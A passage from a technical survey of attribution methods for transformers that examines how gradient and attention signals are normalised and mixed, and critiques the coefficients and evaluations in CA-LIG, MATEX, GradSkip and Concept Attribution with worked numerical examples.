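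Signed scores cause a different problem. In the earlier review "good service, horrible food", the gradient scores were −0.40, 0.00, 0.50 and 0.10. Min-max scaling turns them into 0.00, 0.44, 1.00 and 0.56, so "service", which had no influence, looks like moderate evidence for the negative class. If we scale the attention signal in the same way, the fused score of "good" at λ = 0.5 rises from −0.05 to 0.33. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before min-max scaling, because some of the methods they compare produce signed scores and others don't. In our example, this would give "good" a gradient score of 0.80, the second highest, which is appropriate if the map is meant to show influence in either direction but not if it is meant to show evidence for the class.

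Dividing by the plain sum is risky with signed scores. The four gradient scores add up to 0.20, so the division multiplies them by five. If "good" had scored −0.70, the total would be −0.10 and every sign would flip. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids this.

Standardisation (z-scoring) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It can flip signs too, as Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) warn in *NormEnsembleXAI*. The mean in the review is 0.05, so "service" would become slightly negative. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* favours second-moment scaling partly because zero means "no contribution" in many attribution methods, while the mean has no particular meaning.

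The effective λ also varies between inputs when a scheme computes its constants separately for each input. With min-max scaling, the three-token example had an effective λ of 0.81. An input with the same attention scores but ten times the gradient range would have an effective λ of 0.30. A scheme can instead compute one constant over a whole set of images. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends this for displaying heatmaps, using the 99th percentile instead of the maximum to limit the effect of outliers.

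Neither option is clearly right for mixing. Fixed constants keep the relative scaling of the two signals the same for every input, but if the gradient saturates, the fused map is almost entirely attention. Scaling each input separately restores the influence of a saturated gradient, which helps when its pattern is still informative, but it also stretches a nearly flat signal to full range when its small variations are only noise. If a paper reports λ = 0.5 without saying where its constants come from, readers can't tell which option it used.

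A similar choice arises in methods that use gradients to weight attention heads. *GMAR* (2025) measures each head's gradients by either their L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), then divides by the total over heads. Multiplying all the gradients by ten therefore leaves the weights unchanged, but switching norms can change them considerably. For example, if one head has 100 gradients of 0.01 and another has a single gradient of 0.5, their L1 norms are 1 and 0.5, so the first head gets two thirds of the weight. Their L2 norms are 0.1 and 0.5, so the first head gets one sixth. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) also makes its gradient-based head weights sum to one. It first sets to zero any head below a chosen fraction of the largest, so one extreme head can remove all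 the others.

### Published comparisons

Two studies have compared normalisation schemes for averaging attribution maps, both giving every map equal weight. Both explained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, so neither tested a mixture of gradient and attention signals.

Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, averaged seven maps for each of 2,000 ImageNet images. Without normalisation, the method with the largest scores, PolyCAM, dominated the average. Min-max scaling gave the best insertion score and L1 and L2 scaling gave the best deletion score, with z-scores close behind in both cases. They recommend z-scores as the best balance, with an insertion score of 0.381 and a deletion score of 0.030. They show results for the other schemes only as curves. They also noticed that under min-max scaling,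 maps with many high values, such as Grad-CAM's, still contributed more than the rest.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues combined twelve methods, using 500 images with object masks. These are their results for a plain average. Lower scores are better for sensitivity and pixel flipping, which is another removal test.

| Normalisation | Pixel flipping | Pointing game | Sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
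| Z-score | 0.023 | 0.790 | 0.325 | 0.462 |
| Second moment | 0.023 | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.469 |
| Median and interquartile range | 0.061 | 0.700 | 1.064 | 0.728 |

The first two schemes are practically tied. The third, which subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, should resist outliers but did worse on everything except sparseness, a measure of how concentrated the map is. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues suggest that the median and interquartile range are not smooth functions, which would explain the poor sensitivity score. Another likely cause is that the scheme changes the effective weights. If most of a map's scores are close to zero, its interquartile range is tiny, and dividing by it gives that map a very large share of the average. This would also explain the high sparseness.

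The choice of normalisation scheme made much less difference in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025). Bensmail trained 10,000 simple models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, averaged the explanations of 100 models at a time, and identified which single model each average most resembled. L1, L2, maximum and rank scaling all gave the same median answer. But each average combined explanations from only one method. All four schemes remove differences in overall size, so they can disagree only when the explanations' scores have differently shaped distributions. That is more likely when combining a gradient signal that has a few sharp peaks with an attention signal spread over many patches.

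Evidence from search engines suggests that the choice of normalisation scheme matters less if users choose the coefficient again after changing the scheme. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, studied convex combinations of a keyword score and a semantic-similarity score for documents. They prove that for a single query, any ranking produced with min-max scores can also be produced with z-scores by using another coefficient. The same replacement coefficient works for every query if changing the scheme always rescales the two signals in the same proportion. This was roughly true in their data, so changing the scheme mostly moved the best coefficient up or down. The pattern did not hold when they removed normalisation. It may also hold less well for attribution maps, since saturation can shrink the gradient signal on some inputs and not others.

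The same study gives a reason for caution about ranks. A convex combination of scores beat a standard method for combining ranks on all nine datasets. On the web-search collection MS MARCO, for example, it scored 0.454 against 0.425 on a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. Tuning the rank method raised its MS MARCO score to 0.451 but lowered its score on the question-answering set HotpotQA from 0.675 to 0.621. Bruch and colleagues argue that ranks discard useful information about how far apart the scores are. However, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that percentile ranks worked better than a calibration trained on labelled examples when combining two anomaly scores, though these were single scores for whole images, not maps.

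Normalisation can determine whether a study finds an effect. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compared attribution scores from four CLIP models with human gaze. Without normalisation, no effects appeared. The two larger models showed one of the expected effects under all three schemes tested: clipping negative scores, shifting the lowest score to zero, and softmax. The smaller models showed it less consistently.

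### Scores that use only the ranking

Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order in which the test adds or removes tokens, as long as it breaks ties in a fixed way. The pointing game uses only the top-ranked position, and token-F1 uses only the set of selected words if their number is fixed. The ranking changes only at swap points, so each of these scores is a step function of λ that can change only at those points. In the three-token example without normalisation, the deletion score can change only at 0.59 and 0.83. The result of a test that uses only the top token can change only at 0.83, so it is the same for every λ from 0 to 0.83.

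Ordinary gradient descent therefore can't learn λ from such a score. The derivative is zero on every flat stretch and undefined at each jump, so it gives no direction in which to move λ. Averaging over many images makes the steps smaller and the curve look smooth, but the derivative is still zero almost everywhere.

An exact search is possible for a single short text. Ten tokens have 45 pairs, so there are at most 45 swap points. Testing one λ in each gap covers every ranking without ties. With 196 patches, there can be up to 19,110 swap points, and a coarse grid will miss most of the rankings.

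Gradient-based learning needs a measure that changes smoothly with λ. A ranking-based measure could be made smooth by approximating the ranks, as Bruch and colleagues do in their study of rank fusion. A token's rank is one plus the number of tokens that score higher, and the approximation replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth S-shaped function of the difference in scores. The steepness of the curve has to suit the scale of the scores, since multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as making the curve ten times steeper.

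The other option is to use a measure that depends on the sizes of the scores. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) do this in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. They take absolute values and divide each map by its maximum before optimising the weights, and the best weights vary widely between images. Some of that variation may compensate for the scaling, because a single extreme score in a map changes the weight that map needs.

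## The tunable coefficient in Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients

Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG) explains transformer classifiers by combining token scores from Integrated Gradients with attention gradients, using an explicit mixing coefficient, λ. Mersha and Kalita (2026) introduced the method in *Explainable AI*. Their formula multiplies everything that λ controls by the token scores, so λ sets how much attention gradients count relative to a constant, although they describe it as balancing the two signals. In this section, as in the paper, λ is the share of the attention-gradient term. It isn't the gradient signal's share, because both of CA-LIG's ingredients are gradients.

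### How CA-LIG builds a map

CA-LIG first runs Integrated Gradients at every layer, where ordinary Integrated Gradients runs only at the input. At layer l, x stands for the token embeddings and x′ for a baseline, and a sum over m equal steps approximates the integral:

IG⁽ˡ⁾ = (x − x′) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂x at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

Adding up the entries for one token gives that token's relevance at layer l. Positive relevance supports the class and negative relevance counts against it. Completeness holds in each layer, apart from a small error that depends on the number of steps. Mersha and Kalita use 50 steps.

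CA-LIG uses a zero embedding as the baseline. For a middle layer, this could mean a vector of zeros or the embeddings that the network produces there when its input is zero, and the two can give different scores. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026), a separate method, applies Integrated Gradients to the attention and feed-forward steps inside each layer of BERT, with no mixing coefficient. Suzuki et al. checked whether the product of the two steps' contributions agreed with a direct measurement of the whole layer. The baseline for the attention step affected the agreement most, and the best choice was the receiving token's own embedding instead of zero. This tested internal consistency, not faithfulness, so it suggests that CA-LIG's baseline should be tested but doesn't show that it is wrong.

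The second step computes the attention gradient G = ∂f/∂A for every head and every pair of tokens. Unlike Grad-SAM, CA-LIG doesn't multiply this gradient by the attention weight, so two connections with the same gradient count equally even if their weights are 0.9 and 0.001.

The third step combines the two. Let r be the normalised relevance scores of one layer. CA-LIG computes:

Ā = average over heads of [λ(G ⊙ r) + (1 − λ)r] + I

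The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. G has an entry for each pair of tokens but r has only one per token, so the software has to repeat r to fill a matrix. The natural way to do this is to give every entry in column k the relevance of token k, the token receiving attention. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, as in rollout.

Finally, CA-LIG normalises each row of Ā, multiplies the matrices of all B layers, and splits the result into a positive and a negative part:

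C = Ā⁽¹⁾ × Ā⁽²⁾ × … × Ā⁽ᴮ⁾

C⁺ = max(0, C) and C⁻ = min(0, C)

Mersha and Kalita interpret C⁺ as evidence for the class and C⁻ as evidence against it.

The order of this product looks wrong. Mersha and Kalita number the layers from the input upwards, so Ā⁽ᴮ⁾ belongs to the last layer. With that numbering, rollout puts the last layer first, because the CLS row should start with what the final CLS token drew on and trace it back towards the input. Chefer and colleagues print the same product in their 2020 paper, but they number layers from the output, so their order is correct.

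The difference in order can remove a word from the map. Suppose "food" takes half its content from "horrible" in the lower of two layers, and CLS takes half its content from "food" in the upper layer. All other tokens keep their own content. In the correct order, "horrible" gets 0.25 in the CLS row. In the printed order it gets zero, because the calculation treats the upper layer as the first. This may only be a notation error, and the software may use the correct order.

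### The common factor

Since r appears in both terms and is the same for every head, it comes out of the brackets. If g is the attention gradient averaged over heads, the entry for receiving token j and attended token k is:

Āⱼₖ = rₖ × (λgⱼₖ + 1 − λ) + Iⱼₖ

Inside the bracket, λ sets the balance between the attention gradient and the number 1. Lowering λ makes the bracket more nearly constant, so the attention gradients have less effect on how relevance passes between tokens. It doesn't give relevance more weight compared with the attention gradients, because relevance multiplies the whole bracket at every value of λ.

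The number 1 is large compared with a typical attention gradient. These gradients have no fixed scale, but Cui and Fan's measurements give a rough idea. They found that attention times its clipped gradient averaged about 0.00002. If their vision transformer had the usual 197 tokens, the average attention weight was about 0.005, which implies a typical clipped gradient of around 0.004.

Suppose the attention gradients are somewhat larger, at 0.01. At λ = 0.5, the attention gradient contributes 0.005 to the bracket and the constant contributes 0.5, so the gradient has about 1% of the weight. The two contributions are equal when 0.01λ = 1 − λ, or λ ≈ 0.99. In the terms of the previous section, the effective coefficient is far below the stated one.

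The earlier review "good service, horrible food" shows the effect on a map. Its gradient scores for the class "negative" were −0.40, 0.00, 0.50 and 0.10. We use these as the relevance scores and divide them by the largest, which gives −0.80 for "good" and 1.00 for "horrible". If CLS attended more to "good", the score for "negative" would probably fall, so we assume an attention gradient of −0.01 for "good" and +0.01 for "horrible". The last column gives the score of "good" in the CLS row of one layer, divided by the score of "horrible".

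| λ | Attention gradient's contribution (size) | Constant's contribution | Attention gradient's share | "good" relative to "horrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1% | −0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 8% | −0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.00999 | 0.001 | 91% | +0.65 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 100% | +0.80 |

The map barely changes between λ = 0 and λ = 0.9. About nine tenths of the change in the score of "good" happens between 0.9 and 1, and half of it between 0.99 and 1. Plotting the score in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1 would give a nearly flat curve with a jump at the end, and a reader might conclude that the method is insensitive to λ except for a strange result at 1.

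The sign of "good" also changes. At λ = 1 its score is the product of a negative relevance and a negative attention gradient, which is positive, so the word appears in C⁺ as evidence for the negative verdict even though both factors correctly indicated the opposite. The sign flips whenever the gradient is negative and λ is above 1/(1 + |g|), the point where the attention gradient outweighs the constant. Below that point the bracket stays positive, and the fused score has the same sign as the relevance.

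It is unclear how often this happens in real networks. The two signals can differ in sign, since relevance at a layer covers every later path to the class score and an attention gradient covers one connection. Mersha and Kalita show maps with negative scores, so the products aren't always positive. But the signs in their examples are hard to interpret. In a review labelled negative, "worst" and "lame" receive strong negative relevance. That makes sense if the map explains the score for "positive". If it explains the predicted class, as their description of C⁻ implies, then the negative score means that "worst" counts against calling the review negative.

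The value of λ at which the two contributions are equal depends on the size of the gradients. It is 0.91 for gradients of 0.1 and 0.999 for gradients of 0.001. If the software differentiates a probability instead of the raw class score, this value also depends on the model's confidence. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p = 0.6 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Other things being equal, attention gradients would then be about 24 times smaller for the more confident prediction, so the same λ would produce a different mixture.

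Rescaling the attention gradients before the fusion would make λ easier to interpret. For example, dividing them by their largest absolute value would make the strongest gradient's term equal in magnitude to the constant term at λ = 0.5. CA-LIG normalises relevance, whose scale does not affect the balance between the terms inside the bracket, and leaves the attention gradients as they are.

### The two endpoints

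At λ = 1 the additive term disappears and the formula becomes:

Āⱼₖ = rₖgⱼₖ + Iⱼₖ

With λ = 1, each entry in CA-LIG is the product of an attention gradient and a relevance score. Mersha and Kalita call this setting "a balanced fusion" of the two signals, but a product has no weights to balance, and a reader who knows convex combinations would expect balance near the middle of the range, not at one end. Like the product methods discussed earlier, this setting gives no credit to a token that either signal scores at zero.

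It also closely resembles the 2020 method by Chefer and colleagues, who use:

Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, G ⊙ Rᴬ)

Rᴬ is a relevance score for each attention weight, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs. CA-LIG replaces Rᴬ with one score per token from Integrated Gradients, keeps negative products and normalises the rows.

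At λ = 0 the attention gradients disappear instead, and every row of the fused term is the same list of relevance scores. Mersha and Kalita describe this endpoint as driven purely by the input token. The map then contains no information about which token passed what to which. But it isn't a plain average of the layers' relevance scores either. Suppose that the scores in each layer are positive and add up to one. Adding the identity matrix makes each row sum to two, so normalising halves everything, and multiplying a matrix P of the layers so far by the next one gives:

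P × Ā = ½P + ½(the next layer's relevance scores in every row)

The last matrix in the product therefore supplies half of the final map, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. The last matrix belongs to the top layer in the order that Mersha and Kalita print, but to the bottom layer in the standard order. With twelve layers, the order would determine whether the map mainly describes the raw words or the embeddings just before the classifier.

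### Relevance against the identity matrix

The coefficient λ also changes the weight of the fused term relative to the identity matrix. In rollout, as Abnar and Zuidema define it, each token always keeps half its content and takes half through attention. CA-LIG's fused term has no fixed total, and its size depends on λ.

If the relevance scores are positive and sum to one, and the attention gradients are 0.01, then at λ = 1 the fused term contributes 0.01 to a row and the identity contributes 1, so the fused term makes up only about 1% of each normalised row. Its share rises to 34% at λ = 0.5 and 50% at λ = 0, the same as in rollout. Over twelve layers, the identity alone accounts for 89% of the CLS row at λ = 1 and less than 1% at λ = 0.5. Lowering λ to reduce the influence of attention gradients also greatly increases mixing between tokens.

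At λ = 1, multiplying across layers may have very little effect. In this example, the terms that combine two layers total between 5% and 6% of the single-layer terms. The map is then close to a sum over layers of relevance times attention gradient, as Cui and Fan found for the 2021 method. The order of the matrices would hardly matter either, since a sum is the same in any order. For models with separate image and text streams, Chefer and colleagues correct the imbalance between the identity and the attention part by rescaling the attention part before adding the identity back. CA-LIG normalises after adding the identity, which leaves the imbalance in place.

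Normalising afterwards can also flip signs, because it divides each row by a plain sum of signed scores, which can be negative. If the relevance scores in a layer add up to −4, then at λ = 0.5 the fused term adds about −2 to each row. With the identity included, the row sums to about −1, so dividing by that sum reverses the sign of every entry. At λ = 1 this rarely happens, because the fused term is usually too small to outweigh the identity.

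How strongly relevance counts against the identity also depends on how CA-LIG normalises r, and Mersha and Kalita name two different schemes. Their method section specifies "Symmetric Min-Max Normalization", while their experimental settings specify L1 normalisation within each layer. For the four words of the review, the possibilities are:

| Scheme | good | service | horrible | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
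| Raw relevance | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Min-max, from −1 to 1 | −1.00 | −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Divide by largest absolute value | −0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| L1 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

"Symmetric min-max scaling" could describe either of the middle two rows. The first shifts the zero point, so "service" becomes weak evidence against the class. The L1 scores equal the raw scores here because the raw scores' absolute values already add up to one.

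The schemes' scores differ much more in size for longer texts. At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, L1 scaling gives an average absolute score of about 0.002, while the other two schemes always give the top token an absolute score of 1. The choice of scheme doesn't change the balance between attention gradients and the constant, since r multiplies both. But it can change the size of the fused term relative to the identity by a factor of a hundred or more, and so determine how much the layers interact.

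### What the experiments measured

Mersha and Kalita applied CA-LIG to film reviews, newsgroup posts, Amharic hate speech and images. They used λ = 1 in every experiment. They tried 25, 50 and 100 integration steps and found similar maps, but did not report a comparison of different λ values.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from insertion and deletion tests on a vision transformer pretrained as a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of images. The insertion test started from a blurred image.

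| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 0.374 |
| LRP | 0.448 | 0.437 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 method | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG, λ = 1 | 0.617 | 0.215 |

CA-LIG did best on both insertion and deletion. It led the next best method by 0.050 on insertion and 0.022 on deletion. Its lead over plain Integrated Gradients was more than twice as large on insertion and about six times as large on deletion. The table gives no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller gap would vary with another set of images. Mersha and Kalita call their evaluation on images limited.

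The comparison with the 2020 method is the most informative because the two methods share so much. They still differ in where the relevance comes from, whether negative products are kept and how the rows are normalised, and any of these could explain the improvement. It would be surprising if keeping negative products helped, since Barkan and colleagues found that attention times its gradient did much worse without clipping. CA-LIG may avoid that problem because it leaves out the attention weights, or because relevance suppresses many of the small terms. An ablation would be needed to find out.

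None of these rows measures CA-LIG at another value of λ. At λ = 0, CA-LIG would drop the attention gradients but still combine relevance from every layer, with the uneven weights described above, whereas ordinary Integrated Gradients works only at the input. The 0.144 gain in insertion over Integrated Gradients therefore mixes the benefit of attention gradients with the benefit of using all layers. It is quite possible that λ = 0.99 would do better than λ = 1, since it would restore some of the signs, or that λ = 0 would do nearly as well.

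The text experiments measured token-F1 on film reviews with human rationales. CA-LIG scored higher than the baselines, but so did a variant that uses only the last layer and needs less computation, so at least some of the advantage on this test doesn't depend on combining layers. Token-F1 measures plausibility, so this result is not evidence of faithfulness.

A case study followed one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", through the twelve layers of BERT. Relevance rose at layers 4 and 8 and was highest at layer 12, while the average attention to the CLS token stayed fairly steady. Mersha and Kalita conclude that changes in the embeddings explain the pattern more than changes in attention do. If that holds more widely, relevance may account for most of the fused map. But one sentence is weak evidence, and attention to CLS is a different quantity from the attention gradients that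 CA-LIG uses.

### Cost, and the price of a sweep

CA-LIG runs Integrated Gradients once per layer, so with 12 layers and 50 steps, one explanation takes about 600 forward and backward passes, compared with 50 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Mersha and Kalita recommend CA-LIG for offline work such as auditing models. The last-layer variant takes about as much compute as ordinary Integrated Gradients.

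The computation required doesn't explain the missing sweep over λ. Neither the relevance scores nor the attention gradients depend on λ, so the software can compute them once, save them and build a map for any number of coefficients with a few matrix multiplications. Only the scoring has to be repeated, and insertion and deletion tests need only forward passes. A useful grid would be spaced by the ratio λ/(1 − λ), with values of λ such as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, since an even grid would put nearly all its points where little changes.

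Mersha and Kalita list manual tuning of λ among the method's limitations and propose adaptive or learnable strategies as future work. With the present formula, a learning procedure would get little information about attention gradients. The derivative of a fused entry with respect to λ, before normalisation, is rₖ(gⱼₖ − 1), which is almost exactly −rₖ when the gradients are small. The procedure would therefore mostly adjust the strength of relevance against the identity matrix. Learning λ would first require rescaling the attention gradients and fixing the size of the fused term.

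Mersha and Kalita posted the first version in February 2026 and promised to publish the code once the paper was accepted. The code would show which normalisation they use, how they repeat r across the matrix and in what order they multiply the layers. A revised version of *Explainable AI* has since appeared with the same abstract, which presents the fusion as a strength of the method and doesn't mention the coefficient.

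## Coefficients set by hand or by a grid search

Mersha and Kalita set CA-LIG's λ to 1 and reported no other value. Three other methods use common alternatives: MATEX, for chest X-rays, fixes most of its weights in advance; GradSkip, for vision transformers, was tested with five coefficient values; and Concept Attribution, for CLIP, lets the user adjust a setting. In all three, the stated coefficient poorly reflects how much each signal contributes.

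### Fixed weights in MATEX

Imran, Lee and Lee (2025), in *MATEX*, explain how CLIP matches a chest X-ray to a phrase from a radiology report. They differentiate the similarity between image and phrase instead of a class score. Their map is the sum of four terms:

MATEX map = 0.5G + 0.2F + c(C ⊙ G) + 0.2(M ⊙ G)

G is the gradient signal. F, the attention signal, is a weighted average of the CLS token's attention in each layer, with more weight on later layers. Imran and colleagues call F a rollout, although it doesn't multiply matrices across layers.

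C is a consistency score, which is lower for patches whose attention varies between layers:

C = 1 / (1 + standard deviation of the patch's attention across layers)

M is a prior taken from the text. When the phrase names a region such as the left base of the lungs, M rises from 1 outside that region to a chosen maximum at its centre. The consistency weight c is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The formula looks like a blend of four sources, but G appears in three of the terms. Collecting them gives:

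MATEX map = (0.5 + cC + 0.2M)G + 0.2F

With c = 0.3 and both C and M equal to 1, the bracket is 1.0, so the gradient outweighs attention by 5 to 1 if the two maps have the same scale. Where M reaches 3.5, the highest maximum Imran and colleagues tried, the bracket is 1.5 and the ratio is 7.5 to 1. In a convex combination, these ratios correspond to λ = 0.83 and λ = 0.88.

C is close to 1. The model divides each image into 49 patches, so the average patch receives about 0.02 of the attention. If a patch's attention has a standard deviation of 0.02 across layers, C is 0.98, and even a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.91. The consistency term therefore filters out very little and mostly adds another copy of the gradient.

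The assumption of equal scales is less safe, because the formula does not normalise G and F. Suppose the software scales G to a maximum of 1 but leaves F as attention weights. A patch with a gradient score of 0.2 and average attention would get 0.2 from the gradient and 0.004 from attention, a ratio of 50 to 1.

Imran and colleagues used a validation set to tune c between 0.2 and 0.6 and the maximum of M between 1.5 and 3.5. They state the other weights (0.5, 0.2 and 0.2) without saying how they chose them. Both tuned settings multiply the gradient, so with equally scaled maps the tuning could only move the ratio of gradient to attention between about 4.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, and could never have favoured attention. They also invite users to raise the attention weight, but doubling it to 0.4 would still give a ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favour of the gradient.

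MATEX's prior assigns "right apex" to the right half of the image, but a chest X-ray normally shows the patient's right lung on the left. If the coordinates run from left to right, the prior boosts the wrong lung. The software may handle this correctly, and comparing results with and without the prior would help to check.

Imran and colleagues report no such ablation for any of the weights. They compare only the full method with others, on MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with matching phrases. The main competing method is M2IB, from *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023). M2IB adds noise inside the model to find the parts that must stay free of noise to preserve the match between image and text.

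| Method | Confidence drop (lower is better) | Confidence increase (higher is better) | ROAR+ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.81 | 35.08 | 25.46 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 method | 1.87 | 21.44 | 24.42 |
| M2IB | 0.55 | 45.92 | 38.7 |
| MATEX | 0.51 | 47.55 | 37.9 |

MATEX and M2IB are effectively tied. MATEX is slightly ahead on two measures and slightly behind on ROAR+, which measures how much worse the model performs after retraining on images without their highest-ranked parts. If the published margins of error are standard errors, as Wang and colleagues' are, none of these differences is more than about 1.3 times its own standard error.

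Imran and colleagues describe confidence drop as the loss of confidence after masking the highlighted pixels, yet they treat lower scores as better. These don't fit together, because masking the pixels that matter should cause a large drop. Wang and colleagues define the measure the other way round. They multiply the image by the map, so that mostly the highlighted parts remain, and compute:

confidence drop = average of max(0, o − s)

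Here o is the similarity for the original image and s the similarity for what remains. A good map keeps the important parts, so lower is better. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) also describes the measure as removing the less important parts. The description in *MATEX* is probably a mistake, because it would make MATEX's 0.51 the worst result in the table instead of the best.

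Imran and colleagues' baseline scores exactly match those of Wang and colleagues, including the margins of error. Wang and colleagues measured them on a version of CLIP trained further on radiology data, but Imran and colleagues say they used the pretrained CLIP encoder. If they mean the general-purpose version, the comparison involves two different models and can't show that the weights are good or that adding attention helped.

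### The sweep in GradSkip

GradSkip, from *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* by Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, uses its coefficient to weight attention heads, not finished maps. Each head gets two scores. The first is its gradient flow:

flow = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ × ‖gⱼ‖

Aᵢⱼ is the attention that patch i gives to patch j, and ‖gⱼ‖ is the length of the gradient of the class score with respect to patch j's embedding. The second score is sparsity, which measures how concentrated the head's attention is. It is the Gini coefficient, familiar as a measure of income inequality, applied to the head's N attention weights sorted from smallest to largest:

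sparsity = 2 Σᵤ u·aᵤ / (N Σᵤ aᵤ) − (N + 1)/N

It is 0 when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a few hold nearly all the attention. GradSkip sets the flow of any head below a quarter of the layer's highest to zero. It then divides each type of score by its total over heads and combines them:

head weight = α × flow share + (1 − α) × sparsity share

For example, take three patches with gradient lengths of 3, 1 and 1, and three heads in which every patch distributes its attention in the same way:

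| Head's attention to the three patches | Flow share | Sparsity share | Head weight at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Sparsity doesn't distinguish the first two heads, although the second concentrates its attention on a patch with a small gradient. Flow gives them different scores, but ranks the head with evenly spread attention above the second.

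The flow score already contains attention. Within a layer, the gradient lengths are the same for every head, so heads differ in flow only because their attention differs. Attention therefore still affects the result at α = 1, and gradients still affect it at α = 0 because they determine the relevance scores that GradSkip starts from and its split between attention and residual paths. The sweep compares two ways of weighting heads, and neither endpoint shows how well gradients or attention would work alone.

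Buratti and colleagues ran the sweep on ImageNet validation images with a base-size vision transformer. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for three ways of replacing pixels. The last column is the failure rate on Liu and colleagues' sign test, using the mean replacement.

| α | Mean | Black | Random | Sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
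| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

A coefficient of 0.5 gives the best result in every column, which is good evidence that using both scores works better than using either alone in this setting. It is weaker evidence that 0.5 is the best coefficient. A parabola through the three highest results in the first column peaks at about 0.54, where the result is almost the same as at 0.5, so other values near the middle would probably do equally well.

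The choice of α still affects how GradSkip ranks against other methods. With mean replacement, GradSkip scores 0.45 and beats MUTEX, a much slower masking method, which scores 0.43. At α = 0.75, GradSkip would score 0.42 and fall behind MUTEX. With random replacement, it would keep its lead (0.42 against 0.40).

Buratti and colleagues also varied the threshold below which flow scores are set to zero. Removing the threshold lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.37, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 gave 0.38. A peak this sharp is surprising, because heads below a quarter of the highest flow already have small flow shares and keep their sparsity shares after the cut. The two sweeps cover nine of the 25 possible combinations, so the best α at other thresholds is unknown and may differ. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found that settings can interact in this way, though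 it studied methods that trace predictions back to training examples.

The main comparison used α = 0.5 throughout:

| Test | GradSkip | MUTEX |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-Base: insertion minus deletion | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-Base: insertion minus deletion | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Blood-cell images, ViT-Base: insertion minus deletion | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base: pointing game | 0.868 | 0.861 |
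| ImageNet, DeiT-Base: pointing game | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| Overlap with object outlines, segmentation model | 0.371 | 0.241 |

GradSkip needed about a fourteenth of MUTEX's computation on ViT-Base. These results suggest that a coefficient chosen on one model and dataset can work acceptably on others, although nobody has shown that 0.5 is the best value for them.

However, the DeiT results need checking. Seven of the ten competing methods have sign-violation rates exactly 0.01 higher on DeiT than on ViT-Base for all three replacements, and four have identical insertion-minus-deletion scores on both models. Separate measurements would rarely produce these patterns. Buratti and colleagues plan to release their code after publication, which would let others repeat the comparison.

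### The user control in Concept Attribution

Voicu, Toma and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Attribution and Dual Explainability in Vision-Language Models*, use the plain convex combination. Their coefficient α, called text strength, is the gradient signal's share:

fused map = α × scaled gradient + (1 − α) × scaled attention

They apply min-max scaling to both signals to give them equal influence at α = 0.5. The scaling doesn't guarantee this when one gradient score is extreme, as the section on normalisation showed.

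Voicu and colleagues treat text strength as adjustable but recommend some values. They compared heatmaps at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and preferred 0.8, because lower values highlighted much the same regions whatever the text. Elsewhere they advise setting the strength as close to 1 as possible to show the influence of the text. They also suggest low values for early layers and high values for late ones.

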